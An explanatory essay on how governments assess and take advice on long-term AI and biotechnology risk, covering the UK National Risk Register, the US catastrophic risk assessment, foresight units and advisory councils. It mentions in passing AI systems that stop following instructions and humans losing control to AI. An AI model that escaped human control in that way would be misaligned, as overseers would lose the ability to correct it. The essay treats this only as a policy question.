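# How national governments organise advice on long-term AI and biotechnology risk

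## What governments need advice on and which bodies give it

For governments, a long-term risk is a possible harm whose main effects would come after the few years that budgets and elections cover. Artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology both create such risks. For example, electricity companies might give AI systems more control of the grid each year, without trouble for a decade, until nobody on the staff could run it by hand when the systems failed or stopped following instructions. Made-to-order DNA might keep getting cheaper, and assembling a virus from it easier, until a small group with ordinary training could build a pathogen that spreads better than its natural relatives. Officials today have no victim, date or budget line to point to in either case, and must decide whether to spend money now based on specialists' disputed claims about something that may never happen.

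Few ministers can judge such claims alone, so they rely on others, including people in advisory and coordinating bodies. Advisory bodies give evidence and recommendations but cannot order anyone to act. Coordinating bodies are meant to get several departments to agree on a policy and follow it. Many coordinators work at the centre of government, meaning the offices that serve the head of government directly, such as the White House staff or the UK Cabinet Office.

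### Why ordinary departments handle these risks badly

The philosophers John and MacAskill write in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually work to a horizon of two to five years, and that estimates of a law's cost rarely cover more than a decade. A politician who funds a programme now for a benefit in fifteen years takes the blame for the cost, while a successor gets the credit. The successor may also cancel the programme, which gives voters and firms a reason to distrust the promise from the start.

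Low probabilities make this worse. People respond more readily to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, and they reason from the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that officials who faced the new coronavirus in 2020 may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, when they could have based a forecast on the properties of the virus itself. An engineered pathogen or a new kind of AI system may have no close precedent.

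*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews in 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One interviewee said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what the word means and what return the money will bring, and the ministry has no standard definition to offer. Another compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Nathan and Hyams conclude that part of the neglect of these risks is nearly accidental, because the people who might take up the subject are already overstretched. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, and 16 people are too few to show how common these problems are.

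The harm also concerns more than one department. In May 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee on AI. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, from the Department of Defense to the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's own staff, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Each deals with only part of the problem. A health department can prepare for an outbreak but has little say over which AI models go on sale, while a commerce department may know the AI companies well but employ no virologists.

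Much of the relevant knowledge is held outside government. While the subcommittee was at work, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, co-hosted five public workshops and collected 161 written responses from outsiders. Public comment has limits, though, because companies need not disclose what their own tests have found. Governments also keep some knowledge secret because it is dangerous in itself. Nathan and Hyams give the example of a method for making a highly infectious pathogen. A scientific committee that meets in public cannot discuss such a method, and the official who most needs the details may lack the clearance to read them.

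### The case for bodies that look further ahead

Short-sighted policy is not inevitable in a democracy. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, points out that democracies differ greatly in how much debt they run up, how much they invest in education and how well they preserve their forests. All of them hold elections, so elections alone cannot explain the differences. He also cites a study in which people appeared to value future lives less than present ones, but this preference disappeared once the researcher controlled for their uncertainty about whether those future people would exist or benefit. If people discount the future largely because they are unsure about it, an advisory body that supplies better information should change some decisions.

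John and MacAskill build their proposals on the same idea. They want research institutes inside government that choose their own topics, "posterity impact statements" for laws with effects beyond the usual two to four years, and permanent assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens to advise on the long term. They also suggest a legislative chamber for future generations, but call this idea speculative. Their main evidence for the research institutes is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995, when Congress abolished it. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, but these ratings are weak evidence that Congress made more far-sighted choices.

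González-Ricoy, however, reports survey experiments in which giving an independent body control of a policy did not raise public support for long-term investment, apparently because people did not know what the officials in charge would want. Rules that restricted what politicians could do did better. The policymakers Nathan and Hyams interviewed did not mention commissions for the future as a remedy. Nathan and Hyams distinguish accidental neglect, which new institutions could correct, from neglect caused by competition among states and companies or by an approaching election. An advisory body can do much more about a risk that nobody has noticed than about one that a government is knowingly running to stay ahead of a rival.

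Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight independent offices set up to represent future generations. Israel and Hungary created the two with the most formal powers when growth was weak and unemployment was high, conditions considered unfavourable in theory. These cases count against the doubt, held by some philosophers, that short-sighted politicians would ever create a strong body to restrain themselves.

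A more serious complaint is that nobody voted for these bodies. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a commissioner for future generations, who could delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. Smith (2019) recounts in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* that members of the Knesset justified closing the office by citing its cost and a feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Some religious politicians also saw a secular bias in what the commissioner presented as the interests of future generations. The general worry is that unelected experts can claim to speak for future people, who cannot contradict them, and use that claim to overrule living voters.

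Smith replies that such offices have "derivative legitimacy", a term he takes from the historian Pierre Rosanvallon. An elected legislature creates the office by statute, holds it to account and can take its powers away, as happened in Israel and Hungary. Smith would add regular public participation, above all through panels of randomly selected citizens. González-Ricoy notes that existing institutions need justifying too, since their decisions also affect people who had no say. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026), written mainly with climate change in mind, goes further and treats such bodies as supporting democracy, because they help keep choices open for later generations.

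The reply seems good enough for a body that only advises. A minister who rejects its advice may suffer politically but keeps every power voters gave them. The complaint is stronger against a body that can delay or suspend the decisions of elected people. Even then, legislatures have the final say, and they have used it to close offices. Four of Rose's eight, including the two strongest, no longer exist.

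### Assessing, advising, coordinating and deciding

Much of the debate about these bodies fails to distinguish between four jobs. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how uncertain those estimates are. Advising means telling a government what it could do about the harm, and usually recommending an option. Coordinating means getting several departments to agree on one policy, divide the work and keep to what they agreed. Deciding means choosing what to do, with the legal authority to make that choice and the duty to answer for it.

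Some governments separate these jobs in some bodies and combine them in others. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has had a committee on genetic engineering since the 1970s. The committee recommends and the NIH director decides, according to the NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*. The White House combines the jobs more. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and the National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across departments, but the director of OSTP also manages the council. The AI subcommittee of 2016 had a charter to monitor the technology, give technical and policy advice and foster coordination, which are three of the four jobs. Combining the jobs saves time and staff, but people who represent departments then help assess a risk whose size will affect those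 departments' budgets and powers.

A hypothetical case shows where one job ends and the next begins. A university laboratory tells its government that a newly released AI model gave students real help in redesigning a virus to spread more easily.

The warning should go first to people who can check it. The obvious choice is an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff would need to work with biologists from a public health agency or a defence laboratory. Together they would repeat the laboratory's test and ask what the students could have done with textbooks and a search engine, whether the model helps novices or only trained virologists, and which steps of the work it shortens. They might find that it saves a trained person several months on one difficult step and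 gives a beginner very little help. That finding is an assessment, which should state how confident the testers are but contains no view about what anyone should do.

A separate, standing group of outside experts, such as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in the United States, then takes the finding and advises the government on its options. The government could press the developer to block the relevant answers, require firms that sell made-to-order DNA to check orders and customers more strictly, tighten the rules on dual-use research (research done for good ends whose results could also cause harm), or wait for a second round of tests. The experts might recommend stricter checks on DNA orders because those would work against every model, not only this one, but nobody is bound to follow their recommendation.

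The departments then start to disagree. Health officials want the checks at once, commerce officials fear that customers will take their orders abroad, the intelligence agencies want the whole finding kept secret, and the budget office asks who will pay. A coordinating body at the centre of government has to reconcile these views into one position and make a named department responsible for each task. In Washington that could be the National Security Council, which coordinates US security policy, or the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force. President Trump announced the task force in October 2026 without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Without coordination, one department may tell the DNA firms that they must report suspicious orders while another tells them that the whole subject is classified.

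Someone with the legal power to impose the checks, such as a president, a minister or the head of an agency, must then decide whether to do so. If no such power exists, the legislature has to create it. The decision-maker may reject the proposal on grounds of cost or liberty, which the testers should not have weighed. A rejection would not show that the assessment was wrong or the advice bad. Anyone who later judges the system needs to know which of the four jobs went badly before proposing a new body to fix it.

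### An older system for biotechnology, a newer one for AI

Biotechnology had formal advisory bodies about forty years before AI did. In 1973 biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms asked the US National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, to examine the hazards. The next year a group of them led by the biochemist Paul Berg called on colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Sundaram (2023) stresses in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that no one had yet been harmed and the danger looked remote. The NIH set up its advisory committee on 7 October 1974. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed on broad safety rules in 1975, and the NIH published its first guidelines in 1976.

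Those guidelines are compulsory for researchers at any institution that takes NIH funds for such work, and many companies follow them voluntarily. But the system had a large gap from the beginning, because its founders were thinking far more about laboratory accidents than about deliberate misuse. About 150 molecular biologists attended the Asilomar conference, along with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and biological warfare was not on the agenda.

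AI researchers later copied this format, meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar itself in 2017, where they drew up 23 principles, but these were not tied to grants that a funder could withhold. Advice on AI at the centre of the US government dates from the subcommittee of May 2016. Berg's group had wanted to stop and check before anyone was hurt, whereas the National Science and Technology Council thought it very unlikely that machines would match the broad intelligence of humans within 20 years, and advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It favoured research on the longer-term problems, but argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, so the government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see. That argument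 holds for many policies, but not for measures that are worthwhile only if the severe risk is real, such as testing every new model for help with pathogen design before its release.

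## Finding and ranking long-term risks

Governments have three main tools for noticing risks and deciding which deserve attention first. The first is foresight, the organised study of possible futures, which officials use to prepare decisions, not to predict. Its everyday form is horizon scanning, or searching research papers, patents and news for early signs of change. The second is a risk register, an official list of threats to a country, each scored for likelihood and impact. The third is a special assessment of the worst dangers, which a legislature can order by law, either once or at long intervals.

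A small group might one day build a virus from made-to-order DNA. Horizon scanners could report the falling price of DNA years in advance. A department could put the risk on the register once it was able to describe a definite scenario. If that scenario got only one line in a list of a hundred, the legislature might demand a fuller study.

### Foresight in Finland and Singapore

The Finnish government has to explain its view of the future to parliament, which it does by submitting a Report on the Future once in each electoral term. Parliament's Committee for the Future, made up of sitting politicians, replies to the report. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates the work. According to the OECD, an expert Government Foresight Group helps to prepare the report and also supports the futures reviews that ministries write. Sitra, an independent futures organisation and fund, reports directly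 to parliament.

Singapore keeps foresight much closer to the executive, and its parliament has no committee like the Finnish one. Its defence ministry took up scenario planning in the 1980s. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government started a programme called Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, in which analysts use software to search large amounts of text for weak signals of trouble. The Centre for Strategic Futures opened in 2009 and now belongs to the Prime Minister's Office. It trains civil servants in foresight methods and reports its findings to the heads of ministries.

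Each arrangement suits its country. Finnish governments are coalitions that change often, so a long-term view has a better chance of lasting if opposition members helped to form it. One party has governed Singapore since 1959. Singapore's planners can take secret material straight to the people who write the budget, but outsiders can hardly check what the planners missed. It is hard to show that either system has improved a particular decision about AI or biotechnology.

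The OECD reports that foresight in Finland works best inside the existing structures of ministries, and that a central organisation with too much control risks becoming slow and losing touch with the practical problems of each sector. For example, a health ministry will not change how it licenses laboratories because of a biotechnology scan that only the prime minister's staff read.

Foresight reports also rarely rank risks by funding priority. They describe many possible futures, usually without probabilities. Governments that want a ranking use a risk register.

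### How the UK scores a sudden risk

The UK government keeps a classified list of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it for emergency planners, businesses and charities. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July, alongside a minister's annual statement on resilience to Parliament. It added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process, according to Defence Online (2026). Officials began updating the list continuously in 2025 instead of waiting for each new edition, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity.

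In the UK, each risk has an owner, the government department that deals with the subject day to day. That department estimates the risk's likelihood and impact, and panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review its work (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). Under older internal guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, central officials sent departments a spreadsheet to fill in, and the groups that checked the evidence included specialists in economics, human behaviour and cyber security.

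For each risk, such as a pandemic or a flood, the department scores a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK Government sets out the scales in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, from 0.2% to 1% scores 2, from 1% to 5% scores 3, from 5% to 25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy, essential services and the environment, and base the score on the most severe.

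The pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population. It scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A likelihood score of 4 means a chance of between 5% and 25% in five years, or very roughly 1% to 6% in any one year. No other catastrophic risk scores higher for likelihood, and only one scores as high: a failure of water infrastructure and loss of drinking water. Few people would think these two events equally bad, but they get the same scores because the impact scale stops at 5.

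An engineered pathogen has no obvious single place in this system. If it spread widely, it would resemble the scenario in the pandemic entry, which covers unknown pathogens. A deliberate release could also count as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. BCI noted that the 2025 edition rated large-scale attacks of this kind as catastrophic but less likely than a pandemic. The technology that would make such a pathogen possible is covered in a different document, along with AI. The register gives AI no score of its own, and officials treat it as something that makes other risks worse, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

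### What the House of Lords criticised and what changed

Some of these features respond to earlier criticism. In 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a report on how the government assessed and planned for disasters. At the time, the classified assessment looked only two years ahead, which the committee thought was too short. The committee also argued that plotting likelihood against impact pushed rare disasters down the list, that the process dealt badly with slow-moving risks and chains of failures, and that the government kept too much of it secret. Two New Zealand researchers, Boyd and Wilson (2021), made a similar complaint in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*. They pointed out that the UK's public register mentioned AI once, in passing, and covered nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, the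 global cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

The UK government accepted part of this. It lengthened the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, based the 2023 register directly on the classified assessment, and promised in its *Foreword* (2023) to be more open than ever about risk. But it left long-term challenges such as climate change and AI out of that edition, saying they needed a separate process. In *UK risk register digest*, a reviewer for Professional Security regretted the omission and counted only two uses of "cascading" in connection with linked failures.

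The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term challenges that gradually weaken the country's economy, security or way of life, including terrorism, foodborne disease, AI and engineering biology. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science reviewed the literature on each challenge, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might make one another worse. They suggest that readers follow a scenario from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. Ministers plan to publish another edition before the end of the current Parliament.

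The analysis contains no likelihood or impact scores, because its writers thought that probabilistic methods work less well for problems that are always present and affect whole systems. This is reasonable, but a minister cannot learn from the document whether AI deserves more money than plant pests. The entries are broad. The one on AI covers biased outputs, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyber attacks and a possible arms race, and a diagram adds that advanced AI might help to design bioweapons. It does not discuss people losing control of AI systems. The engineering biology entry covers the accidental release of engineered organisms and the possibility that malicious people could combine AI with biology to make weapons. A schedule of once every few years is also slow for AI, given that the same document reports that the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three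 to four months.

The two documents are formally connected. Each time officials update the register, the owner of each risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. This should catch an AI model that makes next year's cyber attacks more damaging, but it is less likely to catch an engineered pandemic in 2036. Such a pandemic would be too sudden for a list of slow challenges, and it would come long after the two-year period over which officials score deliberate attacks, so nobody has to score it. The same is true of an electricity grid that gradually comes under the control of AI systems and fails a decade later.

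The Cabinet Office is reviewing the scoring method again and intends to apply the results from 2027. Officials are considering using several scenarios for a single risk. A second, more extreme scenario would help with rare disasters, since the "reasonable" worst case excludes extremes by definition. Covid-19 showed the danger of relying on one scenario. Before 2020 the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza, and it has since widened its planning to all five routes by which diseases spread.

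### What a short period does to a rare disaster

An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the period affects a risk's score. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people. The chance of avoiding it is 0.999 for one year and 0.999ⁿ for n years, so the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table converts this chance into a likelihood score using the UK's bands, then multiplies that score by 5, the top impact score. The UK government plots the two scores on a grid and does not publish their product, but multiplying them is a common shortcut in risk management.

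| Period | Chance of at least one event | Likelihood score | Likelihood × impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.20% (just under the boundary) | 1 | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.50% | 2 | 10 |
| 30 years | 2.96% | 3 | 15 |

By comparison, a flood that comes every year and kills 20 people has a likelihood score of 5 over any of these periods. If officials rate its impact as moderate, at 3, the product is 15. The flood therefore ranks well above the rare disaster over two or five years and level with it over thirty.

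Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, gives a very different result. For the rare disaster it is 0.001 × 10 million, or 10,000 deaths a year, which is 500 times the loss from the flood. The short period causes part of the discrepancy, and the impact scale causes the rest, because 10 million deaths cannot score more than 5 however long the period is.

The biggest problem with expected loss is that the 0.1% is a guess, because nobody can count past cases of an event that has never happened. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, quotes an estimate that accidents in risky virus research have a 0.016% to 0.8% chance per year of starting a pandemic, counting all such research worldwide. If such a pandemic killed 10 million people, the expected loss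 would be between 1,600 and 80,000 deaths a year.

The flood comparison holds even across this fifty-fold range, since 1,600 deaths is still 80 times as many as 20. Such calculations are probably most useful for checking whether a ranking holds at the lowest credible estimate. They are much less helpful for comparing two speculative risks. A claimed one in 100,000 yearly chance of a billion deaths also gives an expected loss of 10,000 a year, and no available evidence could show that this estimate is ten times too high or too low. A government that ranked risks only by expected deaths would favour whoever proposed the largest disaster.

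The sum also treats 10 million deaths in one year as equal to 10,000 deaths a year for a thousand years. A country could absorb 10,000 deaths a year, but its hospitals, food supply and government might not survive 10 million in one year. And the sum assumes a constant yearly chance, although cheaper DNA synthesis could raise it and better screening of orders could lower it.

To set a budget, governments also need to know what the money would achieve. Boyd and Wilson recommend that governments ask how neglected a risk is, how easily they could reduce it and at what cost. A large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve research money and little else, while flood defences with a modest but certain benefit may still be worth funding.

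### The US assessment of global catastrophic risk

In 2022 the United States Congress tried a more direct approach to dangers outside ordinary emergency planning by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment across government. According to PolicyRisk, a website on risk law, the resulting report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, examine each threat in both technical and plain language, state the limits of the analysis and propose improvements. The Act also requires Homeland Security and FEMA to turn the findings into a strategy for protecting civilians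 and to test it in a national exercise.

The two agencies gave the assessment to a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the department published it at the end of October 2024. The assessment covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress had asked about "emerging technologies" in general, which Willis and colleagues interpreted as AI and synthetic biology. They discuss synthetic biology under pandemics.

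They worked from published, unclassified literature found through keyword searches of research databases. For each hazard, they asked how it would cause harm, what the harm would be, how good the evidence was, what people could do, and whether the risk would change in the next decade. Harm included damage to ecosystems, the stability of societies and human capabilities, as well as deaths. Their lowest band for deaths was "millions or fewer", so their scale only distinguishes between death tolls far above the top of the UK's scale.

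They did not make probabilities the main result, arguing that the evidence is too thin for several of the hazards and that asking experts for numbers would not help much with a risk as new as AI. The six hazards also arise in such different ways that a single ranking would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they used a chart that shows how far the consequences of each hazard would spread and how good the evidence about it is. A step-by-step description of how a disaster would unfold also shows officials where they could interrupt it, which a percentage cannot do.

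This is more honest than inventing figures, but it gives Congress little help in dividing a budget. The report's firm numbers are for natural hazards that are not getting worse. A very large asteroid strikes about once in 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. The numbers are weakest for the risks that the report describes as rising. Busy readers may mistake a missing number for a small one, though Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability.

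They concluded that AI could amplify other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and leave humans without control over their own affairs. They called the likelihood deeply uncertain because it depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. Companies and government institutes can supply some of the missing evidence by testing AI models, but a review of published papers will always lag behind these tests.

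Willis and colleagues are more definite about pandemics. They expect natural pandemics to become two to four times as frequent by 2100, which could mean one on the scale of Covid-19 every 25 to 50 years. They judge that the risk of deliberate pandemics is unlikely to exceed the natural risk in the next decade, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how changing a virus's genes will alter its behaviour. In one experiment, scientists modified a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, but the modified virus did not kill them. Willis and colleagues expect scientists to overcome many, if not most, of these obstacles within about 30 years, and they think the natural and deliberate risks could then be roughly equal.

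The philosopher Toby Ord, whom they cite, reaches a more alarming view on the narrower question of existential catastrophe. He puts the chance of one within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. The two positions are partly compatible, because engineered pandemics could be rarer than natural ones for decades and still account for most of the danger to civilisation as a whole. In that case, a health ministry planning ten years ahead would be right to prepare mainly for natural outbreaks, but a government planning thirty years ahead should already be funding protection against engineered ones.

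The advice on planning is the weakest part of the report by Willis and colleagues, which recommends that governments develop plans when adequate evidence supports the assessments. Its table of possible measures lists ways to respond to and recover from the other hazards, but gives "not applicable" for AI because nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The UK handles this ignorance better. Its planners prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. For example, a hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm or an AI system caused the power cut.

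There is little public sign so far of the strategy or the exercise that the Act requires. FEMA, which shares responsibility for both, has been under review for most of the time since the assessment appeared. An assessment required by law can still lead to nothing if the future of the agency that should use it is uncertain. In January 2025 President Trump created a council to examine the whole agency and, at about the same time, dismissed every member of the council that Congress had set up to advise FEMA's head. The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026).

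### New Zealand's proposal for an independent body

Boyd and Wilson want a permanent body to do this work, so that it does not depend on one report or the goodwill of one agency. They use the example of New Zealand, where officials keep a national risk register that the public cannot read. It apparently contains 42 risks, from natural hazards to economic crises. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks, a media request led officials to release part of the entry on terrorism, which by then rated the threat as very high. Outsiders could not tell what the rating had been before the attacks, so they could not judge whether the assessment had been sound.

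Before Covid-19, New Zealand's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, although scientists had warned of a coronavirus pandemic since SARS. Decision-makers had not considered border closure and managed quarantine, the measures that later worked best. Boyd and Wilson argue that hiring outsiders to look for flaws in the plans, a practice called red-teaming, might have found these gaps in advance.

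Boyd and Wilson propose a body that would look ahead, collect information on all extreme risks in one place, coordinate the response, stay out of party politics, publish its work, adapt its methods and answer for the results. They argue that individual departments cannot do this because each is busy with daily operations and believes its own risks are the important ones. The body would publish most of the risk register, but could withhold details that might expose security weaknesses or damage foreign relations. Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to the New Zealand government, and Anne Bardsley had also called for outside review of the register, but wanted the Auditor-General's office to oversee it. Boyd and Wilson agree with much of Gluckman and Bardsley's plan. Their main objection is that it concentrates on "inevitable" disasters and omits unaligned AI, nuclear war and synthetic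 biology, which they consider the greatest threats.

Boyd and Wilson propose that an apolitical body set priorities, even though they report that critics fault risk registers for presenting political and ethical choices as technical ones. The body would be less open to this criticism if it published the scenarios, the estimates and the range of disagreement, and left ministers to decide the final order of spending. Finland's experience also suggests that the body would need staff inside the ministries, or its warnings would reach people who had no part in producing them.

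The UK has adopted some of these ideas without creating a new body. In 2026 a team inside government red-teamed the national assessment of emergency capabilities for the first time, covering all 23 capabilities. The Cabinet Office is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine preparations for the most serious crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025. These experts test whether the government is ready for the risks on its list. Departments and the Cabinet Office still mainly decide which risks go on the list and how far ahead to look. An independent body could add most to these decisions, because outsiders reviewing a list of five-year risks have little reason to consider what might happen in ten years.

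## Choosing the form of an advisory body and its members

A government that wants outsiders to question its list of risks must first decide what kind of body they will sit on. Wilsdon, Allen and Paulavets (2014), in *Science Advice to Governments*, gathered descriptions of about twenty national and regional systems and found four common structures, often used side by side: high-level councils, specialised committees, national academies and chief scientific advisers. Governments can also set up temporary commissions, which usually disband once they have reported. But if a harm may take fifteen years to arrive, somebody has to keep watching for it after the first report, so a standing body is usually the better starting point.

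### A council, a chief adviser, a board or an academy

President Trump re-established PCAST, the council of outside experts that advises US presidents, on 23 January 2025 through Executive Order 14177 (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). The order limits the council to 24 members. Two White House officials chair it, and the president chooses the outside members, who work unpaid. The Department of Energy provides its funding and staff. Departments must give the council any information that the chairs request, as far as the law allows.

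A council like PCAST has prestige and a direct line to the head of government, but its agenda is narrower than its title suggests. The executive order requires PCAST to answer requests from the president or the chairs, and does not expressly mention subjects that members choose themselves. Wilsdon and colleagues also found that most such councils focus more on research policy, such as how to fund science, than on what science implies for other areas of government.

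The UK relies more on one person. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, a post created in 1964, heads the Government Office for Science and advises the prime minister and cabinet. Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser, and the central adviser can draw on this network, according to SGI, a comparison of governments by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Dozens of specialist committees work alongside the network, and Nature (2024) reports that one attempt to explain the whole system took 93 pages.

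In a crisis the UK government convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), with different experts for each emergency. SAGE is fast, but during Covid-19 most of its members were biomedical experts, and at first it did not publish their names or the details of its meetings. In mid-2020 a former chief scientific adviser, David King, and other scientists responded by starting a rival group, Independent SAGE, which broadcast public briefings for more than three years. The virologist Deenan Pillay, who chaired it for two of those years, thinks it complemented SAGE. Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, thinks it undermined SAGE and science advice in general, and told Nature that even members of Parliament confused the two groups.

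Susan Michie, a behavioural researcher who sat on a group that advised SAGE, complained that the group's members could only respond to officials' questions and never heard whether their answers had been useful. That arrangement is tolerable in an emergency, when everyone already knows what the problem is. It suits long-term risks badly, because advisers are often most useful when they raise something that no official has asked about.

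German ministries have standing advisory boards of academics. According to SGI, ministries pick the members for their expertise and for a range of academic views, and the boards then largely choose their own subjects. Separate expert councils report regularly on the economy and the environment, and the national academy, the Leopoldina, also gives advice. But boards that choose their own subjects still cannot make the government act on their advice. SGI finds that German governments have used scientific advice in all their significant recent crisis decisions but resist it on long-term reform. For example, politicians have put off pension changes that researchers recommend.

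A government can also commission a report from a national academy. According to the American Institute of Physics, the US National Academies are a nongovernmental institution with a charter from Congress. An agency pays for a study, but the academies choose the panel that writes the report, and the agency does not control what the panel writes. NASA sets the direction of its science programmes mainly through surveys the academies carry out every ten years. These surveys work well for telescopes, which take decades to plan and build.

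Academy studies work less well for AI. The academies' main reports typically take 18 months, and Nature found that requests for them had gradually fallen because policymakers could not wait. The computing power used to train AI models rises more than twentyfold in that time, at the rate of growth that UK officials reported in 2025. By the time a panel finishes its report, the models it studied could be out of use.

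The table compares the four forms. The German column describes the boards inside ministries.

| | Council (PCAST) | Chief adviser and SAGE (UK) | Ministry advisory board (Germany) | National academy (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Executive order | Civil service post, no statute | Usually a ministry's own rules | Charter from Congress, plus a contract for each study |
| Who appoints | The president | The prime minister approves the adviser, who chooses experts for SAGE | The minister, on academic grounds | The academy |
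| Staff | Department of Energy | Government Office for Science | Small office in the ministry | The academy's own |
| Access to secrets | Yes, if members get clearances | Yes for the adviser, case by case for outside experts | Little | Possible with a cleared panel |
| Duty to publish | Yes, with exemptions | No statutory duty, though SAGE came to publish its papers | Mostly custom | Yes, or a shortened version if the report contains secrets |
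| Speed | Months | Hours to days | Months, on its own timetable | About 18 months, or weeks for an urgent study |
| How easily ended | The president can end it or let it lapse | Ministers could end it without a new law | The minister can dissolve it | The government cannot abolish it alone, but can stop commissioning |

Wilsdon and colleagues recommend academies for long horizons and chief advisers for emergencies. Risks from AI and engineered pathogens do not fit this division neatly, because the worst harm may be years away while the evidence changes every few months. A government could reasonably combine a chief adviser, who can read secret reports and answer within a day, with an outside board that picks its own subjects.

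Academies can also work faster than their reputation suggests. The US academies produced some reports within weeks during the pandemic and plan to keep that ability. In Finland, a project at the Academy of Science and Letters tests methods of giving advice in practice. After a 12-year-old shot three children at a school in April 2024, killing one, the project's team took less than a week to summarise the research on bullying and violence and suggest responses. The government has kept asking for these summaries.

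Fast advice is of limited use if nobody knows who should receive it. Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Nature that various agencies interpreted the academy's Covid-19 advice differently and that no one knew who was in charge of science advice on public health. The UK's single chief adviser at least makes it clear who is in charge.

### What the US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

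The United States regulates outside advice more closely than most countries. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972, covers roughly 1,000 committees that cost about $400 million a year in total, according to an opinion article in Scientific American. Congress wanted to know who was advising the government and to stop agencies from taking private advice from the industries they regulated.

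If the Department of Commerce wanted a committee on the use of AI in biology, its lawyers would first check whether the Act applies. The Act generally covers any group that an agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice, but it exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees and committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency. It also does not apply when an official consults several experts one by one, provided that they do not agree on a joint recommendation.

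If the Act applies, the department must consult the General Services Administration, the agency that oversees advisory committees, and announce publicly that the committee is in the public interest. It then files a charter with the relevant committees of Congress. The charter sets out the advisory committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost, how often it will meet and when it will end. The advisory committee cannot meet or do any work until the charter is filed.

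The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the work the committee has to do. It also requires safeguards against undue influence by the appointing official or any special interest. A balanced membership can include people who are not professional experts. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) recounts that Netia McCray, who has long Covid, joined doctors and researchers on the federal long Covid committee in 2025. The administration then abolished the committee.

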